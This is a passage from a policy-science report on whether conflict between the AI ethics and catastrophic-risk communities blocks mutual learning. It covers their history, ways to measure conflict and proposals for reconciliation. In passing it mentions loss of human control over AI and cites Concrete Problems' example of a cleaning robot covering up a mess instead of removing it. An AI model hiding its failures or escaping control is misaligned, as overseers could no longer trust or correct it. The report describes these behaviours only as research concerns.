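# Is the conflict between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates too intense for them to learn from each other?

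## The two camps and the claim that rivals learn most under moderate conflict

For about ten years, people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have worked in two loosely separate communities. The ethics camp prioritizes harms that AI systems already cause or that arise from how society is organized, such as discrimination in automated decisions, surveillance, the mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The catastrophic-risk camp prioritizes large-scale disasters that more advanced systems might cause, including loss of human control over them and, at the extreme, human extinction. Both camps want companies and governments to be more careful, but they have quarrelled in public over which problems are urgent and sometimes over whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

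The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policymaking as a long contest between groups, each united by shared beliefs. One of its hypotheses is that rival groups learn most from each other when the conflict between them is moderate. They ignore each other if there is too little conflict and defend their existing positions if there is too much. If that is right, the level of hostility between the two AI camps affects whether either can learn from what the other has got right.

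### What each camp worries about and how it works

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give a useful description of the two camps, although they dislike the division. They describe the stereotype of each side, under the labels Ethics and Alignment, and then argue against both stereotypes.

In the stereotype, the ethics camp sees AI's harms as symptoms of social prejudice and inequality, which technology reflects and amplifies, and holds developers responsible for what they build. Its work grew out of critical theory, research on algorithmic bias and fairness, and science and technology studies, which examines how research and society shape each other. A typical project measures how a system treats different groups of people, or documents who did the labour behind it and whom it harms. Representative organisations include the AI Now Institute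 in New York and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021.

The catastrophic-risk camp starts from the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want when nobody can spell all of it out in code. Its members tend to treat this as a technical problem, and much of their research is on testing and controlling advanced systems. Some of their ideas go back to mid-twentieth-century control theory, but many of the people came through effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, or longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive today. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley does technical research of this kind. The Future of Life Institute is better known for campaigning. In March 2023 it published an open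 letter, signed by over 30,000 people, asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Later that year, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction.

Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* distinguishes two approaches to policy work in this camp. Advocates can try to make officials and the public care more about AI risk, or they can accept the current level of interest and design policies that reduce the risk while serving some other goal that politicians already hold. An advocate who takes the second approach has an obvious reason to find out what other people want, including the ethics camp.

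The institutions are about the same age. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a history of campaigning by AI researchers, dates the Center for Human-Compatible AI to August 2016 and the AI Now Institute to November 2017, and lists them together as new research groups from one "AI community". So even in 2020, the line between the camps was not obvious to every observer.

One dispute between the camps is about money. Bristow and colleagues record a complaint from the ethics camp that funding and talent flow to existential risk at the expense of present harms, and that the other side has been better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions. They cite, among other reporting, an October 2023 Politico article on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, and the AI advisers it supported in Washington. Ethics organisations rely more on universities and general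 foundations. Gebru's institute, for example, started with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Some people in the catastrophic-risk camp deny that there is any imbalance. The complaint matters here even if the exact sums are unsettled, because one condition for learning is that each side can afford to take part in the argument.

### The objection that the binary is false

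Bristow and colleagues think this picture does damage. They call it a false binary for several reasons, the plainest being that people do not divide neatly into two camps. Someone's view on whether AI will soon do most economically useful work does not determine their view on open-source models, or on whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy. Many people hold combinations of positions that fit neither stereotype. There are also other groups, such as security professionals, the open-source community, regulators, people in the poorer countries where most of humanity lives, and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster.

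They argue that the usual vocabulary makes matters worse. "Near-term" is inaccurate for discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can suggest that people who work on it are short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves, and it may also be wrong, because failures of control could do serious harm within a decade. When "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes biased policing tools, even though these threaten the safety of the people they misidentify. And "ethics" is an odd name for only one side, since the other side's longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy.

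They argue that traditional and social media overstate the conflict. They worry partly that this will be self-fulfilling, because people who come to think in terms of two teams will start to behave like team members. Political scientists call the underlying process ideological sorting, in which opinions that used to vary independently cluster into opposing sets. Sorting makes stereotypes easier to apply and removes what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side has a point.

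This seems right as an objection to classifying people. It is weaker as an objection to the claim that a dispute exists at all, and Bristow and colleagues do not really take it that far. They find real differences between the communities in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, in moral priorities, in academic culture and in how much agency they ascribe to developers. They think the first difference is arguably one of the roots of the rest. They also find a lot in common. Both communities distrust companies that promise to police themselves, support regulation and impact assessments, and fear that design flaws built into the technology now will be hard to reverse later.

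The two labels are still useful if they name only a priority. People in the ethics camp think present and structural harms should come first in AI policy, but they may differ in their politics, training and opinion of effective altruism. A researcher who gives equal weight to both kinds of harm belongs to neither camp, and an organisation can change camps. One advantage of "catastrophic-risk" over "long-term" is that it doesn't imply when the harm would occur.

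### Beliefs, learning and the view of the enemy

The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory and everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on that topic there. These people include researchers and journalists as well as officials and lobbyists. California water policy is the standard example, and American AI policy would be another.

Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) write in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* that people in a subsystem hold beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs, the most general, concern human nature, the relative weight of liberty and equality, and whose welfare counts most. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely give them up. In the AI dispute, Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in catastrophic-risk research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including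 future generations. They find a stronger concern in ethics research for those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Policy core beliefs apply such values to the whole subsystem. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, and how much authority governments should have over markets. "Loss of control over advanced AI is the gravest problem in AI policy" and "the concentration of corporate power lies behind most of AI's harms" are both policy core beliefs. People's values don't fully determine their policy core beliefs. Sabatier and Weible mention conservatives who generally prefer market solutions but accept considerable government intervention against water pollution. Similarly, a committed egalitarian could look at the evidence on AI and prioritize extinction risk.

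Secondary beliefs are narrower, and concern a particular rule or budget, or the state of a problem in one place. In Sabatier and Weible's example, it is easier to change people's minds about what causes air pollution in Los Angeles than in the United States as a whole, because it takes less evidence and fewer people have to agree. Beliefs about which AI policy levers work are also at this level. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) proposes that "near-term" and "long-term" scholars might study these levers together: codes of ethics, publication norms, auditing systems, or publicly naming systems that perform badly. The proposal relies on the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which parties agree on a practical measure without agreeing on why they want it. For example, people who disagree about extinction could still agree that outside auditors should inspect a model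 before release.

Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change, brought about by experience or new information, in what people think or intend to do about policy. If a critic of catastrophic-risk research read the results of a test for dangerous capabilities and was lastingly convinced that the test measures something real, that would be cross-coalition learning at the secondary level. Signing a joint letter only because it was useful that month would not count as learning about the letter's subject. The definition also includes a better understanding of strategy, so someone who discovers that joint letters work has learned something, but only about tactics.

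People filter new information through what they already believe, and they remember defeats better than victories. Both habits get in the way of learning, and they produce what Sabatier and his colleagues named the devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. Both parts of the devil shift seem to appear in the AI dispute. On malice, Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics writers trace all the other camp's concerns to eugenics, and that some people on the catastrophic-risk side have dismissed ethics research as an argument about status or a set of "pet issues". On power, each side feels that it is losing. Ethics writers say that the other camp has hijacked the conversation, while catastrophic-risk researchers say that they are punished socially and professionally for raising their concerns.

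The devil shift is an exaggeration, so a true statement about an opponent's money or connections isn't an example of it, however bitter the tone. To establish a devil shift, a researcher has to compare what people believe about their opponents with what the opponents are actually like, and angry quotations are evidence only of the beliefs.

The devil shift reinforces itself. People who think their opponents are dangerous spend more time with allies and less with those opponents, so they have fewer chances to discover that they were wrong about them. A policy broker can interrupt this. In the framework, a broker is someone whose main concern is to keep conflict within acceptable limits and reach a reasonable solution, regardless of their employer. Bristow and colleagues come close to fitting this description. They suggest, among other things, that institutions give different teams responsibility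 for different AI harms, and that people from both communities empirically test their contested claims, including the claim that the two compete for resources. Unlike a broker, a surprising validator stays on one side while conceding a point to the other.

### Whether the camps are coalitions

Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define coalitions as actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate "in a non-trivial manner", so similar opinions alone do not make a coalition. Coordination can be strong, as when organisations draw up and carry out a joint plan, or weak, as when they exchange information or watch what their allies do and adjust. Edella Schlager, a political scientist, objected in 1995 that the framework gave no good reason why shared belief should lead to coordination. Weible later responded by asking people in a dispute over marine reserves in California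 which organisations they sought to coordinate with, and the resulting clusters matched their policy core beliefs.

The evidence for the AI camps is rougher. Open letters, such as the pause letter, show at least some joint work. On the ethics side, Inga Ulnicane describes an open letter about the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in 2023. In it, more than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit a missed opportunity and objected that it had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. An open letter needs a few organisers who coordinate closely, but its many signatories may do nothing else. The framework's standard is undemanding, so that is probably enough for both camps to count as coalitions, each with a closely coordinated core and many loosely involved members. The ethics camp complains that the other side is better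 organised. A survey like Weible's would be better evidence than lists of signatures.

AI policy's youth is another reason for doubt. Sabatier and Weible distinguish mature subsystems, whose participants have long specialised in the topic, from nascent ones, and they advise researchers to look at periods of a decade or more. AI policy is barely a decade old, and its alliances may be less settled than those in water or energy policy, where most of the early work on the framework took place.

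The third group, the companies, investors and commentators who oppose new regulation, presents a more serious difficulty. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, calls them "AI regulation skeptics" and describes their fear that government rules will stifle innovation, entrench the largest platforms and make it harder for start-ups to compete. The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy* reports that technology firms' submissions on American AI policy often cited a geopolitical contest with China and called for standards that favour the market. To this group, the two camps can look like one opponent. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, a 2025 conference paper by Müller-Perron and a co-author, applied the framework to the Biden years and found two coalitions, one for minimal regulation, which largely got its way, and one for stricter controls. Catastrophic-risk groups that ask for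 binding rules would fit the second coalition, alongside the ethics groups they quarrel with.

Both pictures can be accurate, because how the camps are grouped depends on which belief a researcher uses to divide them. Sabatier and Weible found the same thing in the Californian dispute. Commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine reserves, but they disagreed about what was causing the problem, so they coordinated in different patterns and formed two subcoalitions. Like those fishers, the two AI camps are on the same side over whether the state should regulate AI at all, but they are rivals over which harms regulation should address first. The framework allows for this, since a subsystem can contain one to five coalitions.

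### The moderate-conflict hypothesis

The hypothesis, as Weible and Nohrstedt word it, is that policy-oriented learning between rival belief systems is "most likely when there is an intermediate level of informed conflict between ...". Each coalition must have the technical resources to take part in such a debate, and the dispute must set one side's secondary beliefs against the other's core beliefs, or important secondary beliefs against each other. A conflict between the two sides' core beliefs does not qualify, whatever its intensity.

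The requirement about resources is part of what makes a conflict "informed". A side that cannot read the other's evidence, or has nobody free to produce its own, can only accept or reject what it hears. Both AI camps have trained researchers, so neither fails the requirement outright, but their training differs. A specialist in labour conditions may not be able to check a claim about a model's internal workings, and the person who made that claim may be equally unable to assess a study of how a welfare office uses software. Whether the camps meet the requirement probably varies by topic.

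To illustrate the requirement about belief levels, suppose a catastrophic-risk group favours government licences for the largest training runs. This is a secondary belief, about a policy instrument. A critic in the ethics camp holds, as a policy core belief, that corporate concentration lies behind most of AI's harms, and objects that licences will protect the biggest companies from competition. Bristow and colleagues list an objection much like this one. The licensing group can take the objection seriously because it could change who needs a licence and who issues it, or perhaps even drop the idea, and keep its view of what AI might do. Two groups that disagree about how much an outside audit would uncover are in a similar position, because the beliefs in dispute are secondary on both sides.

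If either camp conceded that the other's concern, extinction or discrimination, should come first, it would give up the belief that defines it. Sabatier and Weible expect people to abandon many secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in the policy core, and they expect the core to change mostly through shocks, such as a disaster or a change of government, and seldom through argument. This is a problem for applying the hypothesis to AI, because the best-known dispute between the camps is about which concern should come first. The likelihood of uncontrollable AI also belongs to the policy core, because it concerns the seriousness of the problem across the whole subsystem, even though it sounds like a factual matter on which evidence could change minds. The hypothesis is therefore most useful for disputes about policy instruments and particular pieces of evidence, where the camps are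 closest to being allies.

Within those limits, Weible and Nohrstedt describe the relation between conflict and learning as an inverted quadratic, a curve shaped like an upside-down U. If *C* stands for the level of conflict and *L* for the amount of cross-coalition learning, the simplest such curve is

*L* = *a* + *bC* − *cC*²

with *b* and *c* both positive. Learning rises with conflict until *C* reaches *b*/2*c*, and beyond that point more conflict means less learning.

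Low and high conflict hinder learning in different ways. When conflict is low, the other coalition poses no threat, so people attend to more pressing business and do not read its reports. As conflict increases, the rival might win a vote or a grant, which makes it worth understanding. When conflict is high, people read the rival's reports to refute them. They defend their own positions out of loyalty, and the devil shift gives them grounds to discount anything the other side produces. At moderate conflict, the threat is large enough to hold people's attention but small enough that changing their minds does not feel like surrender.

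Weible and Nohrstedt write that learning is also more likely where a prestigious forum run on professional norms brings the two sides together, and where the question is tractable, with accepted data and theory to work from. For a given topic, either condition might raise or lower learning at every level of conflict. In other policy fields, tests of the framework's claims about cross-coalition learning have had mixed results.

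The hypothesis is hard to apply to AI because too little conflict and too much can look alike from outside. Bristow and colleagues observe that in many cases the two communities have not interacted substantively. Researchers from the two fields also rarely write papers together. In both cases, the reason could be that people feel no threat and are indifferent, or that they feel too much threat and avoid each other. More confrontation would help if they are indifferent, but less would help if they are hostile. The framework's founders also did not quantify "intermediate" conflict. Anyone who infers the level of conflict from the amount of learning can make the hypothesis fit every case, because any failure to learn can be attributed to too little conflict or too much. The level of conflict has to be judged from other signs, such as the motives people attribute to their opponents and whether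 they engage with their opponents' evidence.

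## How conflict is measured and what other policy disputes show

Political scientists have often studied conflict without measuring it. Metze and Dodge, in *Policy Studies of Policy Conflicts*, repeat an observation that scholars tend to treat conflict as a "background concept" and look at protests or competing values instead. Without a way to tell moderate conflict from mild or intense conflict, nobody can test the hypothesis that rivals learn most when conflict is moderate.

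### The Policy Conflict Framework

Christopher Weible and the public policy scholar Tanya Heikkila developed a framework for studying conflict directly. *Policy Conflict Framework* (Weible and Heikkila, 2017) treats a conflict as an episode with cognitive and behavioural characteristics. The cognitive characteristics are that people's positions on a policy diverge, they see their opponents' positions as a threat, and they are unwilling to compromise. The behavioural ones are what people do as a result, such as lobbying, building networks or competing to frame the issue. Diverging positions alone don't make a conflict, since two people can want different policies without either feeling threatened.

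*Connecting Cognitive and Behavioral Characteristics of Policy Conflict in Oil and Gas Politics* (Weible and Heikkila, 2020) applied the framework to a dispute in Colorado over hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Weible and Heikkila used media reports, public hearings and recommendations from interviewees to find 453 people who were active in the dispute or knew it well. In 2015 they sent them a survey, and 213 answered.

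The survey had questions on each cognitive characteristic:

- For divergence, respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (stop fracking) to 5 (expand it extensively). Their score was the distance from the average answer, 2.96.
- For threat, they rated from 1 to 5 how far their opponents' views and actions threatened them personally or professionally, and how far they threatened Colorado. The two answers added up to a score between 2 and 10.
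- For unwillingness to compromise, they said whether they would accept a policy they currently opposed under various hypothetical conditions. For example, a supporter of fracking might consider strict limits after a disaster or after convincing evidence of harm. The score ran from 1 to 5.

Weible and Heikkila then converted each score to 3 (high) if it was at least one standard deviation above the sample's average, 1 (low) if it was at least one below, and 2 (medium) otherwise. They multiplied the three numbers to give each person a cognitive index between 1 and 27. For example, someone who wanted fracking stopped, scored 8 for threat and scored 4.5 for unwillingness to compromise would get 3, 2 and 3 in this sample, for an index of 18. The average index was 9.48, a little above the 8 that a person with three medium scores would get. Individual scores varied widely, and some respondents perceived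 little conflict even though the dispute is known for its bitterness.

The behavioural index counts how many of eight activities a person had engaged in over the previous two years, including mobilising the public, briefing journalists, countering opponents' arguments and brokering agreements. The average was 5.89. People who did more of these things tended to score higher on the cognitive index. So did people whose contacts were mostly on one side and people whose perceptions of risk and benefit had hardened. A single survey can't establish which came first.

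These indices are useful for comparing people within one dispute, but limited as a test of the moderate-conflict hypothesis. A "high" score is high only relative to Colorado in 2015. In a much calmer dispute, some people would still be one standard deviation above the average and get a 3, so the cognitive index can't show whether a whole dispute has reached an intermediate level. Multiplying the scores also hides differences, since someone with two high scores and one low score gets 9, almost the same as someone in the middle on everything. And the behavioural index measures activity more than hostility, because brokering an agreement counts as much as campaigning against one.

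### Five indicators for the AI dispute

The five conflict indicators in the table below were devised for this report and are not a published index. Three come from the cognitive side of the Policy Conflict Framework. The fourth, bad motives imputed, comes from the part of the devil shift that concerns malice. The fifth, which replaces the count of activities, is whether people engage with the substance of their opponents' evidence, an activity that matters for learning.

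| Indicator | Low conflict | Moderate conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between positions | The camps want much the same policy | They share some aims but differ on priorities or instruments | Each wants what the other wants to prevent |
| Perceived threat | Neither expects to lose anything if the other succeeds | Each expects to lose some money, attention or influence | Each thinks the other's success would be a disaster for its cause |
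| Unwillingness to compromise | Both accept joint measures readily | Both bargain, within limits | At least one rejects any deal |
| Bad motives imputed | Nobody questions the other side's sincerity | Some people suspect funders or institutions | People routinely call opponents dishonest or corrupt |
| Substantive engagement | Few people read the other side's evidence, because it seems irrelevant to them | People address specific evidence and methods | People dismiss the evidence unread or search it only for ammunition |

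The overall rating is the level that at least three of the five indicators share. If fewer than three agree, the conflict is rated mixed. When the two camps behave differently, each gets its own rating.

Suppose a researcher in the catastrophic-risk camp proposes that a new public testing institute spend its entire first budget testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. A member of the ethics camp who studies welfare software supports the institute but wants it to begin with systems that wrongly stop people's benefits. She points out that the proposed weapons test only compares a model's answers with an expert's, so it doesn't show that a novice could act on them. She expects her field to lose a year of funding if the proposal succeeds, but would accept an even split of the budget. She thinks the researcher is sincere, though she suspects his funders of preferring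 dangers that don't implicate their own companies. He agrees that a trial with novices would be a better test, estimates its cost and offers her a quarter of the budget.

All five indicators are moderate here. The two people want the same institution but disagree about its priorities. She fears a loss, though not a disastrous one. They are bargaining over shares, she is suspicious of the funders, and both discuss how the test works.

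If she instead ignored the test, wrote that he takes money to keep regulators away from real harms, and said she would oppose any budget that includes his work, her motives, compromise and engagement indicators would all move to high. Her overall rating would also move to high, although the distance between their positions would hardly have changed. If she had not replied at all, a rater would have to look at what she had said elsewhere about the researcher's camp and its plans to tell indifference from hostility.

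The researcher's concession about the test might be a case of learning if he still held the new view a year later, but it doesn't affect the rating. The exchange would still count as moderate if he had instead explained, in equal detail, why her criticism was wrong.

Rating a dispute from letters, articles and interviews is cruder than surveying the people in it. Weible and Heikkila expect news reports to give a less complete picture of cognitive characteristics, but they note that these reports let researchers follow a conflict over a long period. A survey could also include people who rarely publish. Ratings based on public texts therefore describe the public quarrel between the camps, which may be harsher than most members feel.

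### What studies of other disputes found

The broadest evidence comes from *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009), a review of 80 applications of the advocacy coalition framework over nearly 20 years. According to Weible and Nohrstedt's summary, the review found that learning within coalitions tended to reinforce members' existing beliefs, and results on learning between coalitions were mixed. Of the five hypotheses on learning, the ones about moderate conflict and professional forums had been tested most.

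The mixed results are hard to interpret because the studies differed so much in method. *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest* (Lange, 2016) cites later reviews which found that nearly half of the framework's applications collected data in unspecified or unsystematic ways. If one study finds learning and another does not, the difference could come from the disputes themselves or from how carefully the researchers looked.

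*Advocacy coalitions and pharmacy policy in Denmark* (Larsen, Vrangbæk and Traulsen, 2006) used documents and interviews to study policymaking between 1996 and 2001, when the government deregulated the distribution of medicine. As the framework predicts, the coalitions learned from each other about secondary matters. But Weible and Nohrstedt report that learning between coalitions also reached the policy core, which was unexpected under the framework. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that learning is possible even in a dispute over policy core beliefs, such as the one over which AI harms should come first.

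Lange's own study, a master's thesis, tries to test the hypothesis more directly. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, environmentalists and the timber industry fought over old forests in the north-western United States, and court orders in 1989 halted more than 130 pending timber sales. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 ended the injunctions, set targets for logging and protected large reserves. Lange argued that the plan had reduced conflict to an intermediate level by giving each side some security. She interviewed 20 people who had been involved since before the plan and asked whether their beliefs had changed. They belonged to three coalitions, which gave priority to preserving forests, producing timber or leaving decisions to expert managers.

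Sixteen of the 20 had revised at least one policy belief. The percentages in the thesis imply that 14 had revised secondary beliefs and seven had revised policy core beliefs, with five people in both groups. That fits the framework, in which secondary beliefs change more easily, though seven out of 20 is a lot for beliefs that are supposed to be hard to change.

I would not put too much weight on the thesis as support for the hypothesis, however.

 

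Lange did not measure conflict before or after the plan, and interviewed nobody from a comparable dispute that had stayed fierce. Her interviewees were recalling beliefs from more than 20 years earlier. They mostly attributed their changes of mind to the resolution of the conflict, seeing the plan carried out, and the conditions they observed in forests and communities. Scientific information was not a major influence, even though the plan had generated a great deal of it. People can revise their beliefs during a moderate conflict without learning much from their opponents' research.

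In the Colorado fracking dispute, too, people most often responded to scientific information by keeping their positions or holding them more firmly. Heikkila, Weible and Gerlak (2020) report this in *When does science persuade (or not persuade) in high‐conflict policy contexts?*, using surveys from 2015 and 2017. Whether people changed their positions depended on their perceptions of risk, their networks, their experience with science and how contentious they thought the issue was. The link with perceived contentiousness is some evidence that conflict matters for learning, but it doesn't show that people learn most at intermediate levels of conflict.

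Other research points to conditions that might matter as much as the level of conflict. Koebele (2017), in *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes*, studied a series of roundtables at which Colorado's water users helped to write a state plan. She conducted 40 interviews and surveyed 111 participants. Certain features of the process and a personal preference for collaboration both predicted how much an individual learned. The role of personal preference complicates the hypothesis, because people who like collaborating may both quarrel less and learn more. If so, calming a dispute among people who dislike collaborating might achieve little.

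Koebele also notes an argument that scientific certainty can hinder learning in collaborative settings because it leaves participants less to deliberate about. The framework predicts the opposite. If the argument is right, the deep uncertainty about advanced AI is less of an obstacle to learning than it seems, at least where the camps meet in a well-designed forum.

In *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila propose a more direct way to measure learning between coalitions in Finnish climate policy. They surveyed the main organisations twice. For each pair, they ask whether beliefs moved closer together or further apart between the surveys, and whether the relative reputation of the organisation supplying scientific information helps to explain the change. They also separate communication within coalitions from communication between them, which earlier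 studies tended to mix. Their conference abstract reports no results, but it says that many earlier studies found polarisation to be more common than convergence.

This evidence supports the hypothesis only weakly. Rival coalitions sometimes learn from each other, occasionally about core beliefs, and people in heated disputes often resist scientific information. But the Danish, American and Finnish studies each follow a single dispute, so they can't show whether moderately heated disputes produce more learning than mild or fierce ones. Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible concede in *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts* that the framework's research on learning "has stagnated", and two of the three are among the framework's leading users.

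### The danger of circular reasoning

The hypothesis becomes circular if a researcher infers the level of conflict from the amount of learning. Definitions can also make it circular, though less obviously. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, distinguishes three types of policy subsystem. One coalition dominates a unitary subsystem, competing coalitions fight in an adversarial one, and coalitions in a collaborative one disagree but cooperate, with conflict at an intermediate level. He expects learning between coalitions to be high only in the collaborative type. But that type is partly defined by negotiation, shared access to authority and a reconciled public account of the issue. Coalitions that meet this definition have probably already learned something from each other, so finding learning among them would be weak evidence that moderate conflict caused it.

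The Colorado survey has a smaller version of the same problem. Some of its questions about compromise ask whether people would change their position if they saw convincing scientific evidence. Answering no raises a person's conflict score, but it is also close to saying that they will not learn, so a correlation between the score and a lack of learning would be partly built in. For the AI camps, this report therefore uses "unwillingness to compromise" to mean only unwillingness to bargain, because accepting a deal and changing a belief can each happen without the other.

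Researchers can also label the same dispute differently. Weible and Heikkila describe the Colorado scores as leaning towards moderate to higher levels of conflict, while Heikkila and colleagues call the dispute "high-conflict". Both descriptions are reasonable, but a defender of the hypothesis who could choose either would be able to explain learning in Colorado with the first and a lack of learning with the second.

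The remedy is to define each level of conflict before looking for learning, and to use different evidence for the two. Conflict can be measured by accusations, threats and refusals to bargain, and learning by comparing what the same person or organisation believed at two times. Because learning can reduce conflict by bringing positions closer together, a rating of conflict in one year should be compared with changes of belief in the years that follow. Ideally, the person who rates the conflict would not know whether anyone later changed their mind.

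Even with separate measures, a handful of periods or topics provides only a modest test. The simple curve for the hypothesis has three adjustable numbers, so some such curve will pass exactly through any three points with different levels of conflict. The prediction that learning is highest at the middle level of conflict could still fail, but with three periods it would hold about one time in three even if learning had nothing to do with conflict. A result against the hypothesis would be more informative. Finding that lasting changes of belief regularly followed the most hostile periods, or were just as common after calm ones, would cast serious doubt on it.

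## Two fields and their first quarrels, 2014 to 2022

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than people could take over the world and kill everyone. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early AI researcher who wrote in 1965 that self-improving machines could leave human intelligence far behind. After early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular jobs, and some avoided discussing more ambitious possibilities for fear of losing respect. Baum attributes the revival of interest to Bostrom's sober tone, warnings from celebrities such as Elon Musk, and rapid progress in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

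Technical work on safety soon followed. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, turned the general worry into questions that engineers could study on ordinary systems. These included how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to take a quicker route, and how to stop it from covering up a mess instead of removing it.

The ethics field grew out of evidence about software already in use. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Two annual conferences met for the first time in February 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency in computer systems, and the other on the broader subject of AI, ethics and society. Researchers on algorithmic bias now had their own reviewers and career paths, and less need to follow work on superintelligence.

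The two fields were never completely separate. Prospect's *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality* describes a January 2017 conference on "beneficial AI" in California where the discussion moved from which communities would lose the most jobs to automation to whether superintelligent machines should have conscious experiences. Some people disliked this mix of topics.

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known early complaint in a 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She called worry about superintelligence a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples of those problems included racial bias in the assessment of offenders.

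Other early critics were mainstream computer scientists with different reasons. Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not coming soon, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already. Neither Ng nor Etzioni was asking people to put discrimination or surveillance first. Baum counts them as "presentists" along with Crawford, so some of the bitterness he describes was not between the ethics and catastrophic-risk camps.

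### Four proposals for reconciliation

Baum proposed that people who think AI should serve society, whom he called "societalists", should unite against "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake. Each existing faction included some of both. Societalists could then work on projects that help with both present and future AI, without having to settle which matters more.

Baum had three kinds of project in mind. The first was to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, starting with familiar issues such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. Researchers who formed this habit might keep it as more advanced systems approached, and some might begin to think about future generations. The second was technical research like that in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei thought the paper's problems applied equally to present and future systems,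 and he said people from both factions had praised it. The third was policy work, which Baum favoured because officials who learn to handle today's AI gain expertise they will need later, and because general rules can outlast a particular technology.

Baum's plan requires few sacrifices, but he expects most of the learning to be done by people who start with present harms. He hopes that some of them will come to appreciate the long-term argument. He says much less about what futurists might learn from research on discrimination, apart from the fact that present harms attract more interest.

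Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, proposed a more equal exchange. They argued that people concerned with the long term should study present issues because the policies, research directions and collaborations formed now could shape what happens later. People concerned with the short term could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This comes close to a proposal for cross-coalition learning, since each side would read the other's work for its own purposes.

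Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the words "near-term" and "long-term" were themselves causing misunderstandings, because people used them for four different things:

- capabilities, or whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced;
- impacts, or whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future;
- certainty, or how well people understand the problem already;
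- extremity, or whether to give priority to the largest possible harms.

All four are matters of degree and can vary independently. For example, biased software that exists today might entrench inequality for generations, which would make it a present capability with a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such questions because neither side thought of them as its own. They also suspected that a tension between certainty and extremity drove much of the divide, since the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative. They advised researchers to state such assumptions openly and debate them at conferences and workshops and in journals.

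Researchers who followed this advice would break a policy core dispute into smaller questions. It is hard to settle which kind of AI harm matters most, but two groups could make progress on how quickly a particular capability is improving, or on how long the effects of a biased hiring system last.

The most practical proposal came from Stix and Maas (2021), who in *Bridging the Gap* borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from Cass Sunstein's work on constitutional law. In such an agreement, people back the same measure for different reasons. For example, judges may all decide that a defendant should win, though one relies on liberty and another on precedent. Stix and Maas thought that many disagreements between the AI communities were weaker than they looked, and that the rest need not prevent cooperation.

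In the framework's terms, the parties agree on a secondary belief without changing their core beliefs. Suppose both camps want laboratories to review models before publishing them. An ethics researcher wants this because the police could misuse facial recognition, while a catastrophic-risk researcher wants laboratories to practise caution before they have anything dangerous. They can sign the same document. But if a laboratory later cites the policy as grounds for keeping a model from outside auditors, the ethics researcher may object and the other may not, because they supported the policy for different reasons.

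Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle, vague and no more than a stopgap. These agreements may also reduce conflict without teaching either side much. They work because people do not argue about their reasons, but people are unlikely to revise a belief that nobody asks them to defend. The best effect could be indirect, if people who cooperate on one policy later trust each other enough to discuss their other disagreements.

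Most of these offers came from the catastrophic-risk side. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Prunkl was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. The reviewer called the divide "sore and contentious" and said that each group took a reductionist view of the other's work. The institute covered Stix and Maas the following year. This friendly coverage shows that people in the ethics field noticed the offers, but not that they changed their beliefs.

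### From neglect to hostility

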